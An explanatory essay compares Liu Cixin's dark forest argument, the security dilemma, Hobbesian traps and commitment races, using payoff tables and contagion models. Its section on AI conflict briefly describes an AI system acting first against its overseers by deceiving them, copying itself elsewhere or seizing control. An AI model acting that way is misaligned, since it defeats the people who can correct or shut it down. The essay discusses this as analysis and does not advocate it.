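# Chains of suspicion, the security dilemma and commitment races: how the arguments for acting first compare, and what they say about AI conflict

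## The arguments and the games behind them

Arguments for acting first hold that a party should attack, arm or commit itself to a course of action before another party does, even when neither wants a fight. They appear in political philosophy, Cold War nuclear strategy, science fiction and, more recently, writing on artificial intelligence. The best known outside universities is the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's dark forest argument, which holds that civilizations in space do best to hide and to destroy any others they find. The security dilemma, an older and related idea from international relations, is that steps one side takes to be safer make the other side less safe. Writers on AI have added the commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first so that the other has to adapt.

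The arguments rest on different assumptions and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. One implies that a frightened party should shoot, while another implies that it should back down. Because the arguments are similar, it is easy to take the premises of one and the conclusion of another.

### The dark forest

*The Dark Forest* is the second novel of a trilogy. It came out in China in 2008, and Tor Books published Joel Martinsen's English translation in August 2015. An alien fleet is on its way to Earth and will arrive in about four centuries. Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, has the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie run into Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist, at her daughter's grave. She suggests that he found a new discipline, "cosmic sociology", and build it the way Euclid built geometry. Distance makes this feasible, in her view: from light-years away the messy particulars of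 a society drop out of sight and a civilization becomes a point, which is easier to do mathematics with. She offers two axioms:

1. Survival is a civilization's primary need.
2. Civilizations keep growing and expanding, while the total matter in the universe stays constant.

Ye adds that the derivation needs two more concepts, but doesn't explain them. The chain of suspicion is Liu's term for the regress in which each side doubts the other's intentions, and doubts what the other believes about its own intentions. A technological explosion is a leap in capability so fast that a weak party may soon overtake a strong one. Together, these concepts mean that a party can't avoid a fight simply by talking to its neighbours or ignoring those too weak to do harm.

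Luo Ji spends much of the novel working out the rest. He tests his answer by broadcasting the position of a star some fifty light-years away, and someone destroys the star. He concludes, in a passage that LitCharts' *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis* reproduces, that the universe is a forest full of armed hunters, all trying not to make a sound. A hunter who comes across other life, whether a baby or a demigod, can only "open fire and eliminate them". Luo Ji thinks this solves the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many habitable places.

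That is two pieces of advice, hide and strike, and they need different support. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt the argument as a formal model with computer-checked proofs. Hiding is easier to justify. If some hostile civilizations exist, broadcasting makes detection likelier, and extinction is bad enough, then silence is the better choice. Justifying a strike takes much stronger assumptions. Ou also shows that the two axioms don't yield the dark forest by themselves. Two civilizations can put survival first, share a finite stock of matter and still live in peace if they can check each other's intentions, if something enforces their treaties, or if strikes almost never succeed. Frequent dealings can also keep the peace, since each side can soon punish a breach.

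The idea of a galaxy kept silent by fear predates Liu. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), an April Fools' astronomy paper with serious references to old science fiction, traces it to Leinster (1945), Renmore (1976) and Bear (1987). In *The Forge of God*, Greg Bear uses the image of a lost infant whose crying draws wolves. Fred Saberhagen had been writing since the 1960s about Berserkers, machines that exterminate life wherever they find it. In *Xenology*, the astronomer and novelist David Brin lists such "deadly probes" among the possible reasons for the silence. He also includes a variant he credits to Gregory Benford, in which a paranoid species sends out self-copying probes that home in on any new radio traffic and bomb the source. In these versions, one monstrous or paranoid species is enough to leave the galaxy silent. Liu makes the stronger claim that an ordinary civilization without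 malice would also attack.

### The security dilemma, surprise attack and commitment races

The best-known treatment of the security dilemma is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that buys weapons purely for protection also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour can't be sure what the weapons are for and arms in response, and both end up poorer and no safer. How severe this gets depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

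Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and each can see that the other is thinking the same thing. This is called the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes. Parties that would prefer peace fight because each fears that the other will attack.

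The commitment race is the most recent of the arguments. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a threat it finds credible, even if the threat was made to bully it. The first agent to commit can therefore bully the others, so every agent has a reason to commit early, before thinking hard about what it is committing to.

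### Equilibrium, risk dominance and common knowledge

Game theorists compare arguments like these by writing down what each side can do and how much each combination of actions is worth to each side. An equilibrium is a pair of actions, one per side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria, and both sides may hate the one they are in.

When a game has several equilibria, one common guess is that the players will end up in the risk-dominant one. An equilibrium is risk-dominant when its action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Roughly, it is the choice for someone who has no idea what the other side will do.

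Two people have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose two generals have each learned from spies that the other wants peace. If neither knows that the other has learned this, each can still expect an attack out of fear. The tables below assume that the payoffs are common knowledge. In practice they seldom are, because each party has private characteristics, such as how hostile it is or how much it would lose in an attack. Game theorists call these characteristics the party's type. In the chain of suspicion, neither party knows the other's type.

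### Three games

In each table A chooses a row and B chooses a column, and A's payoff stands first. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this when the choice is between attacking and holding back:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. A does better by attacking in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack, which gives each side 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This result does not depend on fear, because A would attack even a neighbour it knew to be harmless, and a promise of peace from B would not change A's choice even if A believed it.

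The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, and any of them may run off after a hare instead. With attack in the place of the hare:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is now an equilibrium, since A does better by leaving a peaceful neighbour alone (4) than by attacking it (3). War is an equilibrium too, because against an attacker A gets 2 by fighting and 0 by sitting still. Whether A should attack depends on the probability *r* that it assigns to an attack by B. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *r*) on average, and attacking is worth 3(1 − *r*) + 2*r*, so attacking is better when *r* exceeds 1/3. This is A's strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which a party does better to attack first.

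At even odds that the other side attacks, holding back is worth 2 and attacking 2.5, so war is risk-dominant although both sides prefer peace. Now suppose that both countries dig shelters, which raises the payoff from suffering a surprise attack from 0 to 1.5 and changes no other payoff. The strike threshold rises to 2/3, and peace becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium even though neither side has become friendlier.

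In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drives on | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Three of the four cells match the prisoner's dilemma. The difference is the crash, which is now much worse than giving way. There are two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one where it's the other. If B drives on with probability *p*, swerving is worth 3 − 2*p* to A and driving on is worth 4 − 14*p*, so A should drive on only when *p* is below 1/12. (In a third equilibrium both drivers pick at random and drive on one time in twelve, which gives a crash in one meeting out of 144.)

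The games differ here mainly in how fear affects A's best choice. As A becomes more afraid that B will act aggressively, A's best choice stays the same in the prisoner's dilemma, shifts towards attacking in the stag hunt, and shifts towards giving way in chicken. So an argument that fear leads to war works only if the situation resembles a stag hunt, and an argument that a frightening reputation is an advantage works only if it resembles chicken.

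### Which argument is which game

Schelling's homeowner and burglar are in a stag hunt, since both would be happiest if nobody fired. The security dilemma can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If two states want only to be safe, they are in a stag hunt, and reassurance can work. If each would most like to be the only one with weapons, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help. Commitment races are games of chicken, which Kokotajlo uses as an example. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then choose between swerving, for a payoff of 1, and crashing, for a payoff of −10.

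Liu's argument is harder to match to a game. Ou models two civilizations that have already located each other and gets a stag hunt, in which striking is risk-dominant only if strikes usually succeed. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), as cited in Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), applied the two-player game of the Cold War to first contact with aliens and got a similar result, with war as the risk-dominant equilibrium.

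The second axiom, however, suggests a prisoner's dilemma. If matter is so scarce that a civilization gains more from removing a neighbour than from its company, it should strike even a neighbour it trusts completely, and the chain of suspicion is irrelevant. Luo Ji's hunter fires without exception, like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, but the suspicion that is supposed to explain the shot only matters in a stag hunt. The second axiom does not appear in Ou's formal model. A defender of Liu can reply that scarcity matters indirectly, by making hostile neighbours more common, which is close to Ou's reading. On that reading, the decision to strike still depends on how likely an attack is and how well strikes work, and striking is no longer the only option.

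All these tables also have exactly two players. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision whether to strike, and ten of them assume that all the players are known. That simplification is reasonable when everyone able to intervene is visible, but it's a large assumption in a galaxy, where a civilization that attacks can't know who else detected the attack.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

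People often use the same name for two different reasons for striking first. A party makes a preemptive attack because it expects the other side to attack very soon, and a preventive attack because it expects the other side to grow dangerously strong. The usual textbook case of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about how close an Egyptian attack was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Israel worried about what Iraq might be able to do years later.

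Liu's chain of suspicion gives a reason for preemption, and his technological explosion gives a reason for prevention, since a civilization that is harmless today may not be harmless by the time anyone can check again. Ou combines these reasons into a single probability, the chance that the other side is hostile now or will become a lethal threat in the time it takes to verify. Ou points out that this assumes a civilization that becomes able to destroy others also becomes willing to.

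The two reasons call for different remedies and leave different amounts of time to decide. Convincing evidence that a rival has no plans to attack removes the case for preemption, but it does much less to weaken the case for prevention, because the rival can't guarantee what it will want once it is stronger. A party that fears an attack tomorrow has to decide tonight, while a party that fears a rival's growth can usually wait another month, though it will then face a somewhat stronger rival.

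### Three kinds of AI conflict

"AI conflict" covers at least three situations, with different parties and different things that count as a first strike.

Governments competing over AI fear what a rival will do with more capable systems, or with the lead those systems provide. Acting first might mean sabotaging a data centre, cutting off the supply of chips, or going to war.

In a conflict between humans and AI systems, a system's goals may differ from those of the people who train it and can shut it down. Those people can act first by switching the system off, retraining it or restricting what it can access. The system could act first by deceiving them, copying itself elsewhere or seizing control.

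In conflicts between AI agents, systems that work for different owners or pursue different goals meet in markets, on networks or in negotiations. Threats and binding commitments matter most in these conflicts, which are the ones that worry Kokotajlo.

None of these is much like the forest. Liu's hunters are strangers, light-years apart, and any answer to a message arrives years out of date. Governments keep embassies in each other's capitals and photograph each other's territory from orbit. Developers can copy an AI system and run the copies through thousands of tests, but the system can't do the same to them. AI agents might be able to show each other their own code. The novel has a parallel in its invading aliens, who display their thoughts to one another as they think them and need their human ally to explain what a lie is.

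## Liu's chain of suspicion, step by step

In the novel, Luo Ji explains the chain of suspicion to his friend Shi Qiang, a policeman, soon after news arrives that human starships have destroyed one another. Suppose two civilizations have found each other and both are in fact peaceful. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, sets out what A cannot work out about B:

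1. whether B is benevolent or malicious;
2. whether B thinks A is benevolent or malicious;
3. whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent or malicious.

The list goes on without end, and each level after the first gives A a reason to expect an attack even from a benevolent B. B might attack because it has misjudged A, or because it fears that A has misjudged B and is about to attack.

Luo Ji says that on Earth the chain "will only extend a level or two before it's resolved through communication", in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's *The Dark Forest*. He puts this down to a common species, similar cultures, a shared ecosystem and short distances. In space, the fighting is over before the two sides can resolve their suspicions by talking.

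### The battle of the starships

The novel contains a test case in which five warships are leaving the solar system after an alien probe has wrecked Earth's fleet. Each ship carries about 2,000 people. An officer named Zhang Beihai hijacked one of them, *Natural Selection*, and the other four set out to catch him but have now joined him. The crews can talk to each other. Zhang Beihai addresses all five by hologram, according to SuperSummary, and a citizens' assembly backs his choice of route.

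According to LitCharts, interstellar dust will slow the ships so much that the journey will take 60,000 years. Fuel from all five ships might be enough for one or two, but those can't hold everybody. Dongfang Yanxu, the captain of *Natural Selection*, works this out with her two deputies through looks alone. The idea of bombing the others horrifies them. But they can't know whether the officers on the other ships are having the same silent conversation, and they decide they have to act first.

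*Ultimate Law* fires a few seconds before Zhang Beihai can press the button, and its bombs kill the crews of three ships but leave the hulls and fuel intact. The crew of *Blue Space* survive because they had pumped the air out of their ship as a precaution. They destroy *Ultimate Law* and take the supplies. On the other side of the solar system, *Bronze Age* does the same to *Quantum*.

The battle is weak evidence for Luo Ji's theory, though he is delighted and takes it as proof. LitCharts attributes the killing to the ships' inability to communicate directly, which is hard to reconcile with the hologram and the assembly. The ships lacked fuel. Even if the officers of *Ultimate Law* had sworn never to fire and Dongfang Yanxu had believed them completely, her ship would still have needed their fuel. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the second axiom suggests. Suspicion explains why the shooting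 started that day, but the shortage had already given every crew a reason to kill. A fair test of the chain would need two ships with supplies to spare, each unsure of the other.

The battle is also hard to reconcile with what Luo Ji says about Earth. The crews share a species and a culture and are close enough to hold meetings, so by his account their suspicion should have ended after a level or two. A defender of Liu could answer that talking doesn't help unless somebody can check what the other side says, since a captain who plans to fire can promise peace as convincingly as one who doesn't. That seems right, but it makes distance less important to the story than Luo Ji supposes.

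### What the axioms leave out

Ou showed in *Dark Forest Theory* that Liu's two axioms also hold in some peaceful worlds. In one of these, a guardian punishes attackers. If strikes succeed with probability *q*, the guardian only needs to destroy attackers with probability *q*² to make holding back the better choice. When *q* is 0.7, holding back is still better even if about half of attackers escape.

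Whether repeated dealings can keep the peace depends on how far apart the neighbours are. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, and against a neighbour who responds to any attack with permanent war, restraint is the better choice as long as the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. A civilization that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year gives a payoff half as much weight if it is 69 years away, so Ou's condition holds for neighbours up to about 35 light-years apart. At a tenth of that discount rate, the limit is nearly 350 light-years. But a victim can punish an attack only if it survives, and Liu's hunters aim to exterminate their targets.

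To rule out such worlds, Ou adds five conditions to the axioms:

1. No authority in the universe can enforce an agreement.
2. Nobody can verify anybody's intentions, since peaceful and hostile civilizations can send identical messages.
3. Signals travel no faster than light, so news is stale when it arrives and replies take years.
4. A civilization's capability may leap ahead in less time than it takes to exchange messages.
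5. Once two civilizations have located each other, striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the attacker's chance of survival.

Of the five conditions, the ban on verification produces the chain of suspicion, and the leap in capability is the technological explosion. If any one of the five is missing, some part of the dark forest conclusion doesn't follow. The last condition requires only that striking first is sometimes worthwhile, so it doesn't assume the conclusion. It leaves open whether striking first is worthwhile against a neighbour who is probably harmless.

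### How one fear feeds another

Ou turns the regress into arithmetic. Let *p* be the base threat, the combined chance that the other side is hostile or soon will be, and so will strike whatever its neighbour does. (Ou writes this as π.) At the bottom of the chain the probability of an attack is simply *p*. One level up, some peaceful parties may attack out of fear. Write *F*(*r*) for the share of peaceful parties that would strike if they put the probability of an attack on themselves at *r*. The probability at each level then depends on the one before:

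*r*ₙ₊₁ = *p* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*r*ₙ), starting from *r*₀ = *p*

The result now depends on *F*. If we simply assume that *F*(*r*) = *r*, then 19 per cent of peaceful parties attack when everybody fears an attack with probability 0.19. Each level then closes a fraction *p* of the remaining gap between the estimate and 1, so the estimate approaches 1 from any starting point above zero. Even if only one neighbour in a hundred is a threat, the estimate passes one half after 68 levels.

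This looks like Liu's argument in a single line: a speck of doubt, repeated for ever, makes war certain. Ou's essay originally drew just that conclusion, and Ou withdrew it in a revision of 27 September 2026. The algebra had been right. The trouble was in the assumption, which requires some peaceful civilizations to be astonishingly jumpy. If *F*(*r*) = *r*, then one peaceful civilization in a hundred would exterminate a neighbour over a 1 per cent risk, and one in a thousand would do it over a risk of 0.1 per cent. Neither the axioms nor the five conditions imply anything of the kind. (Game theorists do have models in which the cost of attacking is private and varies enough to produce some very jumpy parties.)

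Here is how the chain runs from a base threat of 0.1 under three assumptions about when peaceful parties strike:

| Level | *F*(*r*) = *r* | All strike above 0.3 | Half strike above 0.05, half above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If all peaceful civilizations are alike, the higher levels of the regress (what they think about what we think, and so on) add nothing. When the base threat is at or below their common threshold, none of them strikes, so they give each other no extra reason for fear. When it is above the threshold, they all strike at once, and the chain reaches certainty in a single step.

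In a mixed population, the chain can stop after only some parties strike. In the last column, the nervous half strike immediately, which raises the danger to 0.55, but the calmer half hold back because their threshold is 0.7. If their threshold were 0.5, they would strike as well. So a peaceful party may have good reason to worry about how nervous other peaceful parties are, but whether it does depends on the population and can't be inferred from the regress alone.

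### Where the threshold comes from

Ou derives the strike threshold by comparing two risks of extinction. A party that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, which has probability *rq*. A party that attacks dies if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Attacking is therefore safer when

(1 − *q*)*q* < *rq*, or *r* > 1 − *q*

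If an attack also costs *K*, and extinction is a loss of *M*, the threshold becomes 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*). The added term is tiny for a civilization that values its survival far above the price of a missile.

However bad extinction is, a trace of fear does not necessarily justify a strike, because attacking can also get a party killed. The badness of extinction therefore counts on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Raising *M* without limit lowers the threshold only to 1 − *q*. If strikes work half the time, a civilization that cares only about survival should still tolerate a 49 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack.

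The derivation favours attack in one respect. An attacker's risk, (1 − *q*)*q*, doesn't contain *r*, so the model assumes that a successful strike also prevents whatever the other side was about to do. That can't be true for both sides when both fire, because destroying the people who launched a missile doesn't stop it once it is in flight. If strikes always cross like this, firing never reduces the attacker's risk. It leaves the attacker just as exposed to the incoming missile and adds the danger of provoking a neighbour who would have waited. Real cases will mostly fall somewhere in between, which puts the threshold above 1 − *q*. The assumption is reasonable for the novel's starships, where seconds decided who lived, but much less so for attacks between stars.

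### A chain that stops short of war

Suppose the base threat is 0.1 and strikes succeed with probability 0.7, so the threshold is about 0.3. A civilization that expects its peaceful neighbours to hold back faces a 7 per cent chance of extinction if it waits and 21 per cent if it attacks, so it waits. Its peaceful neighbours reason the same way, so the threat stays at 0.1 and the chain goes no further.

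Yet striking is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a peaceful party that thinks other peaceful parties are as likely to strike as to wait. The hostile tenth attack regardless, so the probability of an attack is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, well above the threshold. Waiting now carries a 38.5 per cent risk of extinction, while attacking still carries a 21 per cent risk. In general, when the cost of a strike is negligible, striking is risk-dominant if *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0.45 here.

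The calculations give different results because they start from different beliefs about what peaceful civilizations will do. In the chain of suspicion, they are assumed to hold back unless something frightens them enough to shoot, and at these numbers nothing does. In the risk-dominance calculation, a civilization starts with no idea what its peaceful neighbours will do. It should shoot if it believes that more than 22 per cent of them will.

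Game theory offers one way to choose between these beliefs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published it in 1993, and Ou proves the result for this game, with a computer check. Suppose nobody knows *q* exactly and each side has its own slightly imprecise estimate. A civilization that puts *q* above 0.9 strikes even if it expects every peaceful neighbour to hold back, because its threshold is then below the base threat. A civilization with an estimate just under 0.9 has to allow for a neighbour whose estimate is just over, so it strikes too, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates. Similarly, a civilization whose strikes hardly ever work holds back whatever it expects its neighbours to do, and that reasoning extends to successively higher estimates. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.45. Above that, everybody strikes, even though everybody would be better off if nobody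 did.

This regress does reach a conclusion, and a defender of Liu could fairly call it a chain of suspicion. But the doubt driving it is about how well weapons work and what the other side believes about them. When estimates of *q* fall below 0.45, the same reasoning leads every peaceful party to hold back, even though intentions are no easier to verify. The argument also requires each side to know that the other exists and is deciding whether to strike, which is a strong assumption in a dark forest.

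### Two simulations

Ou also ran two simulations, each with twelve runs of 3,000 steps per setting. In both, civilizations mostly learn to hide, but the results on striking differ widely.

In one simulation, a hundred civilizations inherit their behaviour. Some strike whatever they find and some don't, and the offspring of survivors replace the dead, with occasional mutations. A failed strike reveals the attacker to its target, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. With the numbers used above, a tenth of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding seven times in ten, the formula makes striking risk-dominant. In the simulation, however, strikers fell to 2 per cent or less of the peaceful civilizations in every run, because discovery was rarely mutual. Most victims had not found their attackers and were no danger to them, so the attackers risked a failed or visible strike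 for little gain in safety. Striking survived only after Ou made 30 per cent of civilizations hostile, raised the success rate to 95 per cent and made strikes invisible to bystanders. Even then, strikers became a majority of the peaceful civilizations in only four runs out of twelve.

In the other simulation, civilizations reason using a version of the threshold formula and learn how dangerous the universe is by watching what happens to others. They also grow, and their capability sometimes jumps fivefold. A strong civilization's strikes on a weak one nearly always succeed. Peaceful civilizations struck a median of 36 per cent of the civilizations they found. They struck 68 per cent of those no more than a fifth of their size, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were larger. Only 13 per cent of newcomers survived their first hundred steps.

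The difference in strength explains most of the disagreement. Against a nearly helpless neighbour, *q* is close to 1 and 1 − *q* is close to 0, so the only deterrent is the loss the attacker takes from striking. Ou set that loss at one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction. The civilizations start out believing that about one discovery in two hundred ends in destruction, which is already enough suspicion to justify a strike on such a neighbour. When Ou made the loss from striking a hundred times larger, the median fell to 1 per cent. When Ou fixed all capabilities at the same level, no peaceful civilization struck first.

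With no hostile civilizations, the median was almost unchanged at 37 per cent. This is the closest either simulation comes to Liu's vision, in which ordinary civilizations without malice kill what they find. But the killing depends on differences in power, and equals, who have the most reason to fear each other, mostly leave each other alone. Ou chose the settings, and the results depend heavily on some of them, especially how much a civilization loses by striking. The results are therefore better evidence about the argument than about how civilizations in the galaxy actually behave.

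### The phrase in writing about AI

Writers have applied Liu's vocabulary to AI mainly in discussing the rivalry between the United States and China. The newsletter axrlab (2026) proposes a "dark model theory" to explain why governments find it hard to share open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In this theory, security replaces survival, chips and other inputs that only one side can use replace scarce matter, and self-improving AI replaces the technological explosion. The author doubts that AI will improve itself in this way but thinks it is enough that governments believe it might. On this view, each government has a reason to undermine the other's progress as well as to withhold its own. As a sign of this, the author cites American accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable, a method called distillation.

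The chain of suspicion in this account is just the worry that a country that shares its models will get nothing back. But a government that knew its rival would never reciprocate would also refuse to share, so the problem is a prisoner's dilemma rather than uncertainty about what anyone thinks. The players meet every few months, and each can stop sharing as soon as the other does. Repeated dealings can support cooperation under those conditions. The newsletter makes an exception for research on machine consciousness, on the grounds that countries could study it together because none of them would gain by getting there first.

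An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is closer to Liu's meaning, though it is about mistrust between Washington and Beijing in general. The essay argues that China could do nothing to remove American doubts short of letting America wiretap its leaders or embarking on unprecedented political reform. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how large the doubts are, since a government that can't rule out an attack may still reasonably think one very unlikely.

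*The Dark Forest Has to Do With It*, a personal essay, calls the alignment problem (getting a capable AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) "structurally identical" to the dark forest, because people can't fully inspect what such a system can do or verify what it wants. This covers only the bottom level of the regress. The higher levels would need a system that wonders what people think of it and might act out of fear of the answer.

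In Chinese, 猜疑链 (the chain of suspicion) is part of a much larger popular discussion of the trilogy. Zhang describes threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu in which users read Earth as China and the invading aliens as the United States. An answer along these lines from the Communist Youth League's official account drew more than 80,000 votes. These readers draw lessons about nuclear deterrence and cultural influence rather than AI.

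Chinese specialists make related arguments about AI in the usual terms of strategic studies. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI and strategic stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that the spread of AI from conventional into nuclear forces makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and arsenals harder to assess. They want China to strengthen its own AI forces and also to seek common rules. They focus on how weapons affect a crisis, which corresponds more to *q* in Ou's model than to each side's guesses about what the other is guessing.

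Luo Ji would not have expected the chain to extend far between two governments on one planet. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI, the first since 2024. Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, expects less from them than Luo Ji would. Xiao does not think the talks can end the competition, but argues in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that they could help the two countries manage shared risks and keep the rivalry from turning into a crisis.

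## Hobbesian-trap models: attacking out of fear of being attacked

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition made men attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) lists several names since given to the idea of attacking out of distrust: Thucydides' trap, the Hobbesian trap, the security dilemma, the spiral model and Schelling's dilemma.

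Schelling described Liu's regress 48 years before the novel, in his example of an armed householder and a burglar: the burglar may fear that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Schelling also built a formal model in which either side may attack because of a false alarm. Knowing this, each side becomes quicker to attack, which gives the other a reason to be quicker still. Neither has to be hostile. Talking doesn't help in this version, because promises don't make the warning systems more reliable.

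### How a few hostile governments set off the rest

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, replaced the false alarm with private preferences. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. (The model can also describe a decision to attack.) Government A's payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −*d* |
| A arms | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

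Here *d* is the loss from being unarmed when the rival arms, and *μ* is the gain from being the only one with the new weapons. A's cost of arming is *c*, which only A knows. This cost is higher if A's leader wants to spend the budget on something else, and lower if the leader enjoys the prestige of a new missile. B's cost is also private and is drawn independently from the same distribution. Every possible cost is below *d*, so either government would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival.

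A government with a cost above *μ* wants to hold back as long as its rival does, so most pairs face a stag hunt. Governments with a cost below *μ* arm whatever their rivals do. They are rare if *μ* is small, but other governments may still be unable to ignore them.

Often they can't. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability *p* does better to arm when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*

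Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. One government in eighty has a cost below 0.1 and arms regardless. That small danger makes governments with costs up to 0.22 arm as well, which raises the share to 2.8 per cent. At that share, governments with costs up to 0.38 arm too, and so on. By the fifteenth round everybody arms, even a government with a cost of 8 that would have been happy to live in peace. The model has no other equilibrium at these numbers.

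Baliga and Sjöström found the exact condition for this. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. The contagion reaches everyone, however small *μ* is, if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

They call this the multiplier condition. If it fails and *μ* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments hold back.

When *μ* is tiny, a government with cost *c* arms once it puts the chance of its rival arming above *c*/*d*. The condition therefore requires that, for every probability up to the most reluctant government's threshold, the share of governments willing to arm over a risk that size is at least as large as the risk. At least 10 per cent must be willing to arm over a 10 per cent risk, and at least 1 per cent over a 1 per cent risk. Ou's recurrence with *F*(*r*) = *r* lies exactly on this boundary. That assumption is much less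 absurd when governments are deciding whether to order some warships than when they are deciding whether to exterminate a neighbour.

The table compares the example above with one in which low arming costs are rare. In the right-hand column, the share of governments with costs up to *c* is (*c*/8)² and *μ* is 0.9, so about one government in eighty still arms regardless.

| Round | Costs spread evenly | Low costs rare |
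|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% arm | 1.3% arm |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 100% | 1.8% |

The two populations contain the same share of governments that arm regardless. They differ in how many others are almost as ready to arm. In the right-hand column there are too few of these to pass the fear on. (Universal arming is still an equilibrium there, but fear of the hostile few doesn't force anyone into it.)

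The trap therefore needs considerable uncertainty. If each government knows its rival's cost to within a narrow range well above zero, the multiplier condition fails. If one government's preferences are common knowledge, contagion cannot occur. It also does not occur in Andrew Kydd's earlier model, which has two kinds of state, greedy ones and ones that only want security. When greedy states are rare enough, the security-seeking states have no reason to arm.

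The argument does not rely on risk dominance. In the left-hand column, two governments with costs of 7 each arm even though peace would be risk-dominant if they could see each other's costs.

### What talk can do

Suppose the two governments can exchange messages before they decide. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty or commitment and that a hostile government can send them as easily as an honest one. Each government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so each seems to have a reason to call itself peaceful.

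An honest scheme in which tough governments say "Hawk" and mild ones say "Dove" doesn't work. A rival that heard "Hawk" would be inclined to arm, so the toughest governments would rather say "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that any scheme with a single dividing line of this kind ends in an arms race for certain. Their solution divides governments into three groups:

- Very tough governments, with the lowest costs, say "Dove" and then arm.
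- Fairly tough governments, with slightly higher costs, say "Hawk".
- Normal governments, the great majority, say "Dove" and arm only if the rival says "Hawk".

If one side says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm. If both say "Hawk", neither arms, because a very tough side never says "Hawk", so each can infer that the other is willing to hold back if its rival also holds back.

Each group does best by sending the message expected of it. A very tough government intends to arm anyway and wants an unarmed rival, and saying "Dove" gives it the best chance of one. A normal government also says "Dove", because arming is so expensive for it that it accepts a small risk of staying unarmed while its rival arms. A fairly tough government won't take that risk, because it can arm cheaply and would be badly hurt if it were caught unarmed. Saying "Hawk" gets it into more arms races, but it always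 knows what its rival will do next.

This stops the contagion because the fairly tough no longer say "Dove". Fear spreads from the very tough to governments with slightly higher costs, then to those with slightly higher costs again. Without the fairly tough, the governments that say "Dove" have a gap in costs just above the very tough, and if few enough of them are very tough, fear can't spread to the rest.

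With evenly spread costs and *μ* at 0.1, as before, 15 per cent of governments are very tough, 7 per cent are fairly tough and 78 per cent are normal. Neither side arms in 62 per cent of meetings, compared with none before. In just under a quarter of meetings, a very tough government arms against a normal one that believed it, and in the rest both arm. The chance of peace rises to about 85 per cent when *μ* is 0.01 and 95 per cent when it is 0.001, and approaches certainty as *μ* approaches zero.

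The authors find examples of all three strategies in history. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to talk Germany out of a race to build battleships. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The third example is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later reached successful arms agreements with it.

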